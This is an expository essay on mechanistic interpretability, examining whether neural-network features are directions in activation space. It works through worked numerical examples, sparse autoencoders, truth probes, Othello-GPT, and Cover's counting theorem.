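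In the original coordinates, the steering vector for a readout w is Cov(γ)⁻¹w. Adding it changes the reading of another concept, with readout u, by u · Cov(γ)⁻¹w, which is zero exactly when the two concepts are orthogonal after whitening. Park and colleagues expected this orthogonality for causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language. According to Lee and colleagues, Park's team confirmed it in LLaMA-2 7B for concepts such as gender and English-to-French translation.

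Orthogonality is weak evidence because unrelated concepts would look orthogonal under almost any theory. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) call this line of work's orthogonality results trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. In a LessWrong version of the critique, they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones, whitened them and found the same geometry.

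Park and colleagues also tested hierarchies of concepts. They found that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", v_mammal − v_animal, is nearly orthogonal to v_animal. This did not hold when they replaced v_animal with a random vector, v_random. But Lee and colleagues point out that this result was almost inevitable. A random vector is nearly orthogonal to v_mammal, so the dot product of v_mammal − v_random with v_random is close to −‖v_random‖², which is not zero.

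The objection doesn't affect the algebra, since one can compute which displacement corresponds to a readout for any inner product. The causal inner product may still be a good choice, but to show that it is, researchers would have to add the resulting vectors to activations and check that they change one concept without changing others, and do so better than vectors from other inner products.

Lee and colleagues stress that the theory covers only the activation just before the final scores. Yet *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that probes for truth are most accurate in middle layers, and Lee and colleagues report the same for probes and steering vectors for sentiment. The theory also starts from pairs of words that differ in one concept, so it does not extend easily to a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite.

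### Encoder and decoder vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two vectors for each dictionary entry, an encoder vector that reads from the activation and a decoder vector that helps rebuild it. If an SAE learned "cat" and "happy" as separate entries, the decoder vectors would be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To reconstruct every activation exactly, the encoder vectors would have to be (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), each 37 degrees from the decoder vector of the same entry. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which set of weights contains the "true" features. On their account, one set corresponds to representation vectors and the other to probe vectors, so they need not be equal.

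However, an SAE's training also penalizes large numbers in its code, which can lead it to learn different entries from the ones a researcher has in mind. For example, suppose activations have a third number and texts about kittens add (0, 0, 1) to the cat vector, now (1, 0, 0). A kitten text without happiness has the activation (1, 0, 1). With separate entries for "cat" and for what distinguishes kittens from other cats, the code for this text contains two ones, and the penalty is 2λ. If the kitten entry instead has the decoder vector (0.71, 0, 0.71), it can reproduce the activation alone with a value of 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The penalty for texts about adult cats stays the same.

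To get this saving, the SAE has to turn the cat entry off for kittens. The encoder vector (1, −0.75, −1) does this, giving 1 for an adult cat and 1 − 1 = 0 for a kitten, and it still ignores happiness. Researchers call it absorption when a specific entry takes over part of a general one in this way. The cat entry now means something like "cat, unless it is a kitten", although a reader who looks only at its strongest examples might label it "cat".

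A probe trained on the label "cat" has to include kittens. The probe's vector is (1, −0.75, 0), about 39 degrees from the SAE's encoder vector. The decoder vector for "cat" can stay at (1, 0, 0), so steering with the cat entry may work normally even though the entry misses kittens. Steering with the kitten entry also adds the general cat vector. An SAE with absorption can reconstruct every activation perfectly, so a low reconstruction error does not rule out absorption.

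### Accurate detectors that steer badly

Marks and Tegmark tested whether accurate probes for truth also make good steering vectors. They gave LLaMA-2 models two example statements labelled true or false, then a third statement such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and measured how much more likely the model was to output "TRUE" than "FALSE" as the next word. They then added each probe's vector to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They scaled the vector so that adding it raised the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. A score of 0 means the change had no effect on the answer, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse.

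The probes were built from different statements, about the locations of cities or about whether one number is larger or smaller than another. The table gives the scores on Spanish translations for the two larger models.

| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
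| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
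| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model the mass-mean vectors steered far better. The cat example suggests why. Scaled in the same way, the probe vector (1, −0.75) becomes (0.64, −0.48), which adds one unit of "cat" but also removes 0.6 units of "happy". Steering with a truth probe's vector may likewise push other features in the wrong direction. In the 70B model the gap was small in most cases, and logistic regression was slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false when the training statements were about cities.

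Even with a single method, better detection did not always mean better steering. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but the mass-mean steering scores in the 13B model fell from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for the drop, which did not occur in the 70B model.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a closer connection between detection and steering. He steered Llama 2-7B-Chat with difference-in-means vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when a behaviour's positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering vector, and when the differences between the two examples in each pair pointed in similar directions.

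These findings are compatible with those of Marks and Tegmark. Braun's first result is about how well the groups separate along the difference in means, whereas a trained probe can be accurate by relying on directions in which the groups hardly differ on average, like the second channel in the example by Haufe and colleagues. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but correlations across 36 datasets in one model cannot rule out other causes, such as differences in how well the questions measure each behaviour.

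Braun also compared steering vectors from seven types of training prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors had distinct directions but performed similarly. We would expect this if they contained similar amounts of the target feature mixed with different other features. In the cat example, (1, 0) and (1.36, 0.48) both add one unit of "cat", so a test that measures only "cat" gives the same result for both.

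Dictionary entries can also mislead because two entries that are active on the same texts can affect different parts of the model. A May 2026 note by Anthropic researchers gives an example from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns a dictionary for the outputs of MLPs. Two of its entries were active on the word "green", had similar top examples and favoured similar output words. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one entry changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second entry fed into later entries about hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second entry changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

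The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking entries, in which only one entry per group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the entries in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each entry most. The score improved to 0.446 when Opus also saw the output words that each entry directly makes more likely, and to 0.355 when it also saw a list of the later entries that each one feeds into. The sample is small and the researchers describe work in these updates as preliminary, but the first score is a reason to be cautious about predicting an entry's effects from the texts that activate it.

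### Whether one of the vectors is the feature

Elhage and colleagues describe activations as sums of representation vectors, so under their definition the representation vector is the best candidate for the feature. The representation vector for "cat" can stay the same while the difference in means and the probe vector change. The difference in means depends on the choice of texts, and the probe vector changes if the model starts to represent another feature that overlaps with "cat".

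Researchers cannot observe the representation vector directly. If they label every text for both "cat" and "happy" and find the two vectors whose sum best reproduces the activations, they get (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". If they label only "cat", the same procedure gives (1.36, 0.48) for "cat". Any correlated feature they leave out distorts the estimated direction, and nobody has a complete list of features for a real language model.

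There is also a case for defining a feature by its readout, because a feature matters to the model's behaviour only if later layers use it. But later layers do not single out one vector either. A neuron that responds in proportion to the presence of cats and ignores happiness needs weights in the direction of (1, −0.75). A neuron that only detects whether a cat is present could use weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.8, since happiness alone gives 0.6. And if there are more dimensions than features, many probe vectors give identical readings. For example, when the third number in every activation is zero, (1, −0.75, 5) works as well as (1, −0.75, 0).

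The difference in means is the right vector for removing information, according to a 2023 theorem by Belrose and colleagues that Marks and Tegmark draw on. It is the only single direction that can be projected out of the activations to leave a linear predictor of a yes-or-no label no better than a constant guess. Projecting out the probe vector (1, −0.75) would leave everything along (0.6, 0.8), where cat texts still average 1.2 more than the others. Projecting out the difference in means, (1.36, 0.48), makes the two averages equal, although it also removes some of the information about happiness.

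Researchers should therefore expect different methods to give different directions for the same concept. In the cat example, the probe vector and the difference in means have a cosine similarity of only 0.55, even though the model has a single cat feature and represents it linearly.

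## Whether the definition makes the linear representation hypothesis true by definition

Some descriptions of the linear representation hypothesis mention directions twice, first to explain what a feature is and then to explain how networks represent features. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write that a model reaches conceptual understanding when it forms features "as directions in latent space", which is another name for activation space. They then introduce the hypothesis that these features are best thought of as directions. This wording invites the objection that the hypothesis is true by definition:

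1. A feature is a direction in activation space.
2. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions.
3. So no experiment could refute the hypothesis. If a network stores something in another way, that thing is merely "not a feature".

If astronomers defined a planet as a body that moves around the Sun in a circle, no observation could refute the claim that all planets have circular orbits. Mars has an elliptical orbit, so it would not be a planet.

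Beckmann and Queloz's wording is more circular than their evidence. They discuss the Golden Gate Bridge entry in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was also active on pictures of the bridge and mentions of it in other languages, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. Something other than a direction could pass both these tests and the steering test.

A defender of the hypothesis can reject premise 1 and define features without mentioning directions. They can also keep premise 1 and reject premise 2, by taking the hypothesis to be that directions are enough to explain what a network computes. Finally, they can replace the general claim in premise 2 with separate claims about named features, which also means giving up premise 1.

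### Defining features without directions

If a feature is a function of the text, as Garg and colleagues propose, only an experiment can show whether a model represents it linearly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered this definition and two others: a feature could be a property humans understand, or one to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote the paper with the last definition in mind, although they called it slightly circular.

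Defining a feature as a property that gets its own neuron in a large enough network still makes the hypothesis partly true by definition. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of activation space, so any property with its own neuron has a direction. A property that networks of every size stored nonlinearly would not count as a feature. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, similarly argues in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that the definition makes sense only if large networks do give each property its own direction. The part of the hypothesis left to test is whether smaller networks, which do not have enough neurons, use directions for the same properties.

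### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of a feature defined independently of directions uses the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data contained only lists of moves. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of tiles at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% error of linear probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer of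 ReLU neurons had an error as low as 1.7% on Othello-GPT, but above 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

They also showed that the model uses this information. They adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board. This looked like a clear counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

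*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same model with different labels. The paper labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" and "white". Linear probes for black, white and empty classified at most 75% of tiles correctly. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99% halfway through the network and 99.6% at their best, slightly better than the nonlinear probes for colour.

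A simplified example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one reading, r, is 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another reading, t, is 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A black disc then gives (r, t) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white disc gives (−1, 1) or (1, −1). Each color occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white. Two ReLU neurons can separate them, because ReLU(r + t) + ReLU(−r − t) is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned a calculation of this kind.

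### Whether the new labels rescued the hypothesis

A sceptic could say that the researchers tried one feature, found that it was not linear, and replaced it with one that was. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that even the nonlinear representations they constructed could be seen as linear ones with "more exotic features". Nanda and colleagues discuss an example from physics, where gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a neuron outputs 9 for a distance of 3 and 16 for a distance of 4, it represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". If any function of the input can be a feature, a researcher can always find one that is represented linearly, because the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector is itself a function of the input.

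In Othello-GPT, however, there is evidence for "mine" and "yours" besides the accuracy of the probes:

- **Neurons.** Nanda came across the idea by looking at individual neurons. One was active on odd-numbered moves when tile D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were the other way round.
- **Attention.** Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention module, attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.
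- **Rules.** *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's.
- **Steering.** Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a single vector at each layer. The model's predicted moves then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method of Li and colleagues and 2.72 with no change to the activations.

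The steering result is especially useful because a label chosen only to make a probe accurate may not give a vector that changes the model's moves correctly. It also shows that the nonlinear edit's success was weak evidence for a nonlinear representation, since adding a vector worked as well. Nanda and colleagues then found a direction for whether the latest move had flipped a disc, which they had not expected the model to represent. Subtracting its vector reduced the errors for the altered board from 1.69 to 0.49.

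The outcome was also uncertain beforehand. Nanda reports at second hand that Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. In Nanda's account, Olah's prediction did not specify which features would be linear, so it would have been hard to refute. But together with the other evidence, the prediction makes "discovery" a better description than "rescue".

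Linear probes can read whether a disc in Othello-GPT is "mine" or "yours", but they still read its colour poorly, even though colour is a function of the moves and the activations contain it. If every function of the input is a feature, Othello-GPT refutes the claim that networks represent all features as directions. The hypothesis is consistent with both results only if it is restricted to features that the model uses. To identify those features, researchers need evidence that does not assume features are directions, such as the behaviour of the neurons and attention heads.

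*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examines whether models learn the Othello board at all. It criticises the methods behind the original evidence and tests retrained language models with other kinds of probe. Whether a model learns the board is a separate question from whether it stores the board linearly, since it could learn the board and store it nonlinearly.

### Directions as a complete description

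Smith distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong version, in which they represent all or the vast majority this way. He considers the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false.

Smith calls a direction an "atom" and uses "feature" for the concept or variable that the network works with, so he does not accept premise 1. But people who do accept it can restate his strong hypothesis as the claim that features, meaning directions, are enough to explain the whole computation. In the discussion under the essay, he says that a mechanism with a clear function would count against this version if it were difficult to explain in terms of directions.

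"Enough" has to mean more than enough to reconstruct the activations, because the axes of any space already reproduce every activation exactly. For example, the activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first axis plus 4 times the second. Adding more directions doesn't help either. Smith imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with too many entries could instead learn nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape. With enough entries, it could learn one for every activation in its training data. Its reconstructions would be perfect, but it would explain nothing about how the model works.

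Smith's main objection to the strong hypothesis draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system can act on something without representing it explicitly. AlphaZero, a chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. If it prefers move A to move B because of a search 200 moves deep, it may not represent the reason anywhere. This example shows that a complete list of features might not explain everything a system does. It is less convincing as an objection to a claim about activations, because AlphaZero's search happens outside its network. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and offers the example only as a clear case of what is possible.

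*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* calls sums of feature vectors an incomplete description and adds that programs are notoriously hard to read when they treat memory as a plain list of bits. A correct list of directions could be similarly hard to interpret.

Smith also separates the strong hypothesis from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning humans can understand. For example, a network might have a direction that counts how many times it has repeated a step, which would have a clear function but might not correspond to anything in the text. One reader replied that existing techniques may be unable to tell whether a variable has no direction or has one that nobody can interpret. Smith thought the two cases could be distinguished, and gave circular features as evidence against a theory of independent one-dimensional directions.

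Another reader asked whether MLPs are counterexamples, since they apply nonlinear functions. They are not counterexamples to a claim about how features are stored, because a nonlinear operation can take its inputs from directions and write its results to directions. But the reader added that the hypothesis does not claim much if the operations are very nonlinear. Explaining the computation would then require describing the operations as well as listing the directions.

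Even in Othello-GPT, the directions for the board do not fully explain how the model finds legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model also has simpler ways of finding legal moves late in the game. Those might use directions too, but the success of the board probes does not show that they do.

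Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. By then he thought it more defensible to claim that directions are the network's internal format without assuming each has a human meaning, but he remained sceptical of that too.

### One claim for each model, layer, feature and dataset

Lee and colleagues argue that no experiment can refute the weak hypothesis. If researchers find a nonlinear representation, a defender can always say "that wasn't one of the *some* features!" The strong hypothesis is easier to refute, and they count circular features among the counterexamples. But they leave out Smith's phrase "the vast majority". With that phrase included, a few counterexamples don't refute the hypothesis, and it is unclear how anyone would count all the features.

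Their solution is the requirement mentioned earlier, that each claim name a feature f, a model M, a layer or other location l, a set of texts D and a tolerance ε for error. The researcher also has to specify the correct label y(x) for each text x and a way to measure errors. The two claims that Lee and colleagues distinguish then become:

- **Formation:** there are a matrix W and a constant vector b such that Wa + b predicts y(x) with an average error of at most ε over D, where a is the activation for text x at l.
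- **Use:** if formation holds and the researcher changes the activation in a specified way, the model's output changes as it would if the feature had changed.

For example, let M be Othello-GPT, l its fourth layer, D the test games and ε 2%. Formation holds for "mine, yours or empty", with an error of about 1%, and fails for "black, white or empty", with an error of 25%. A defender can propose a different feature after seeing the second result, but that is a new claim, and the original one still fails. The steering experiment then tests whether the model uses the first feature.

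The tolerance matters because a linear probe can do better than chance on a feature that is not linear. In Othello, guessing the most common colour of each tile at each move is right 61.8% of the time, and the linear colour probes clearly improve on this with 75% accuracy. Lee and colleagues make a related criticism of statistical tests of the hypothesis, which can reject one particular alternative, such as activations with a Gaussian distribution, without showing that the representation is linear.

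Their definition of formation has two gaps. First, it is closer to what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility than to linear representation. In the earlier example with four neurons for coloured shapes, colour meets the definition even though it is not represented linearly. Second, the definition limits only the average error, so a probe can pass even if it always fails on some rare kind of text.

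Second, researchers can take the labels from the activations themselves. Lee and colleagues explicitly allow the numbers in an SAE's code as labels. If the label is "this entry is active", a linear probe can copy the SAE's encoder, which also uses a dot product plus a constant, and make no errors in any model. The original circularity then returns, because the label is itself defined using a direction. To avoid this, researchers would have to get the labels from the texts without using the model.

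### Tools that can return only directions

Lee and colleagues found that researchers often assume the hypothesis to justify methods such as linear probes, steering vectors and SAEs. Their survey lists 38 papers that do this, compared with 11 that give supporting examples and 6 that give counterexamples (a paper can appear in more than one group). Lee and colleagues accept the empirical findings of these papers but think the case for using linear methods is weaker if nobody has tested the hypothesis for the feature and layer in question.

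An SAE can only find directions, so the fact that it finds them cannot serve as this test. In the Othello example, the four points were (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). An SAE could rebuild them from four directions along the axes, two for r and two for t. Each point would need two entries with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The SAE could also use one diagonal direction for each point, such as (0.71, 0.71) for (1, 1), with a value of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favours the diagonals because their penalty is lower. The reconstruction is perfect, but the dictionary has one entry for "black disc, black to move", another for "black disc, white to move", and so on. It has no entry for the owner of a disc, although ownership is the variable the model uses.

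If the activations lay along a curve, the SAE would still return directions, and a larger dictionary would reduce its error. A low reconstruction error therefore shows that a sum of a few directions can approximate the activations, but not that the model computes with those directions or that no other kind of description would be simpler.

A linear probe is more informative when the researcher has fixed the labels, because it can fail, as the colour probes did. But a failure could mean that the model lacks the information, stores it nonlinearly or represents a different feature linearly. Li and colleagues could rule out the first explanation only because they also trained nonlinear probes. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2021 study likewise found that a nonlinear probe recovered sentences' grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

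Nonlinear probes can mislead in the opposite way. Nanda points out that a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it. Li and colleagues guarded against this by using a small probe, comparing it with probes on a random network, and changing the activations to see whether the model's predicted moves changed. Their probe passed all these checks, but they had not considered a simpler linear description that was also available. A fair test of whether directions are the right unit therefore has to compare linear and nonlinear descriptions, and try more than one set of labels for both.

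### How far each reply succeeds

Defining features as functions of the input keeps the linear representation hypothesis from being true by definition for any feature that a researcher specifies before looking for its direction. It does not produce a plausible hypothesis about features in general. That would require a way to decide which functions matter to a model, and selecting the ones that turn out to be linear would make the hypothesis true by definition again.

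Of the three replies, only the view that directions are a complete description keeps the popular definition and is still a claim about networks as a whole. It is too vague to test properly until its defenders specify how many directions they allow, how accurately the directions must account for the activations, and which parts of the model's behaviour they must explain.

The approach of Lee and colleagues works best for individual experiments, provided that the labels do not come from the model's own activations. It also requires anyone who uses linear methods to test each new case, because success with the discs in Othello-GPT is no reason to assume that a language model represents truth or sentiment in the same way. The bare statement that features are directions is circular, but the claim that Othello-GPT represents the owner of each disc linearly at its fourth layer is not, because it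 could have turned out to be false.

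## Which of the infinitely many directions count as features

A space with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and each gives a number for every text. In the earlier example, a cat text adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (0.6, 0.8). The direction (0.89, 0.45) has a dot product of 0.89 with a cat text, 0.89 with a happy text and about 1.79 with a text that is both. If every direction is a feature, so is this mixture, which is the same problem as "cat plus car" earlier. The definition needs a rule for selecting which directions count.

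One could count a direction as a feature only if the activations' values along it match a label, such as "is about a cat". This excludes fewer directions than you might expect, because in a space with enough dimensions some direction matches almost any labelling of the inputs.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

We can arbitrarily label the two French texts from the difference-in-means example, calling the one with activation (3, 4) "yes" and the one with activation (5, 2) "no". The probe vector (−3/7, 4/7) has a dot product of 1 with the first activation and −1 with the second. We can find it by solving two equations with two unknowns. Similarly, in a space with d dimensions, every labelling of d texts has a perfect probe vector if their activations are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. This is practically always true of random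 points.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out what happens with more points. N points have 2^N possible yes-or-no labellings. If the points are in general position, a flat boundary through the origin can separate exactly

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

of them. A probe with a constant has one more adjustable number, so for such a probe d is the number of dimensions plus one.

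*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds the points one at a time. If a boundary that produces a given labelling of the old points can also pass through the new point, nudging it either way gives the new point either label, so that one labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can get only one label. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of achievable labellings for N + 1 points in d dimensions is the number for N points in d dimensions plus the number for N points in d − 1 dimensions.

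For the four corners of the square in the Othello example, a probe with a constant term has d = 3, so by the formula it can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. It cannot separate "black or white" or its reverse.

A linear probe can fit half of all possible labellings when there are twice as many texts as adjustable weights. In large spaces, this fraction drops sharply around that point. A probe with 4,096 dimensions and a constant can fit every labelling of 4,097 texts and half of the labellings of 8,194, but with 5% more texts than that, it can fit only about five labellings in a million. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight. The same count applies to curved boundaries that are linear in their weights. A quadratic boundary in 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million weights, so it could fit any labelling of 8.4 million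 points in suitably general position.

Testing the probe on new texts exposes most of these accidental fits. Random labels for individual texts have no pattern that also holds for new texts, so the probe's accuracy falls to chance. But some arbitrary labels do have such a pattern, and the probe can still predict them on new texts.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word, but it can still predict them in new sentences because the same words appear again. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity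 as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the largest did nearly as well on random labels, which have no grammatical meaning. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right, with 45 tags to choose from. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

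Researchers still use the method, with controls suited to each study. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed it.

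Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a random labelling, because the model cannot have represented it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after a method that looked highly selective in other tests also predicted 74% of randomly assigned parts of speech correctly. Each random label depends only on the word, and the model's activations identify the word. A direction that predicts the random labels therefore uses information that is in the activations, although nobody would count the random labelling among ELMo's features.

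Control tasks are a good way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model's representations or the probe's own ability to learn the labels. But they test one label at a time, and someone has to choose that label first, so they cannot pick out a model's features from all its directions.

### Sparsity as a selection rule

The rule researchers most often add is sparsity, which is built into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It selects a whole set of directions at once, based on how few of them are needed to represent each activation.

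Suppose a model has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and each text has exactly one of them, at some positive strength, so all the activations lie on three rays. If you may use only one direction to describe each activation, you need exactly these three. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is useless because no activation lies along it. If you may use two, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough. For example, the activation (4, 3), which lies along (0.8, 0.6), is 4 times the first plus 3 times the second. So (0.8, 0.6) counts as a feature only because of the limit on directions per activation.

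In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a theory of which directions are features. They postulate a list of M features, which they call atomic, such that every text's activation is exactly a weighted sum of the features' directions, with no negative weights and at most K positive ones. The directions need not be orthogonal, but no 2K of them may be close to linearly dependent, since otherwise two different sets of weights could produce nearly the same activation.

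Their first theorem says that if the postulate is true and the features vary richly enough, no other list does as well. Any other list that describes every activation exactly has to fall short in one of these ways:

- It has more than M directions and still needs at least K for some text.
- It has M directions and needs more than K for some text.
- It has fewer than M directions and needs at least 2K for some text.

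In the example with three rays, M is 3 and K is 1. The two axes form a shorter list, and representing (4, 3) takes both of them, which is exactly 2K directions. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared only lists with the same M and K.

### What the richness condition excludes

"Richly enough" means that every combination of K features occurs in some texts, and that the features' values within each combination vary freely rather than in a few fixed proportions. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that interpretability researchers should prioritise consistent features, describes similar conditions in the older mathematics of sparse dictionaries.

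The earlier example of three colours and three shapes shows why the condition matters. If "blue" and "square" always have a value of 1, all blue squares have the same activation, so sparsity favours a single direction for "blue square" even if the model computes colour and shape separately. If the two values varied independently, blue squares would fill part of a plane that no finite list of single directions could cover, so "blue" and "square" would be the atoms.

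No real collection of texts can satisfy the condition. With 100,000 features and K = 32, there are more than 10^124 combinations, and many make no sense, such as a text written entirely in both French and Japanese. The theorem shows what sparsity could determine under ideal conditions, but a theory of real models needs a result that also holds for limited data and imperfect dictionaries.

### The recovery principle

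Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that have fewer than M entries and reconstruct the activations only approximately. It still requires the right K, but it replaces the richness condition with two weaker ones. For any two features, enough of the texts that contain the first must lack the second, and the values of active features must be spread out. Under these conditions, an SAE with close to the lowest possible error recovers the most common atoms, and larger SAEs recover more of them.

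Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who has a very small vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" would keep descriptions of that scene short, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another for "without a sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better once the two often appear apart.

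The guarantee is weak because it covers an atom only if that atom is more common, by some constant factor, than all the atoms that do not fit into the dictionary combined. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms. SAEs did much better than this in the paper's simulations.

The conditions also exclude features that imply one another, such as "kitten" and "cat". Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for these, with a weaker conclusion. In the earlier example, "cat" added (1, 0, 0) and "kitten" added (0, 0, 1), so a kitten text had the activation (1, 0, 1). That activation also equals 2 × (1, 0, 0) + (−1, 0, 1). Both descriptions use two directions, and "kitten" is active on the same texts in both. An SAE can therefore identify which texts have the feature even though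 the data don't determine the feature's direction. This complicates the definition of a feature as a direction, because many concepts are special cases of others.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries on the vectors of 90 million texts, allowing 32 active entries per text in the smallest SAEs and 128 in the largest. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

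Common features should persist as dictionaries grow. Of the 4,096 directions in a medium-sized SAE, 72.6% for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the other model had a match in every larger SAE. Comparing the texts on which entries were active, instead of their directions, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

SAEs trained on different texts should share features. One study compared SAEs trained on the full data, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the datasets not built from Wikipedia, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions had matches. For principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most, at most 15% had matches, with a median of 1%.

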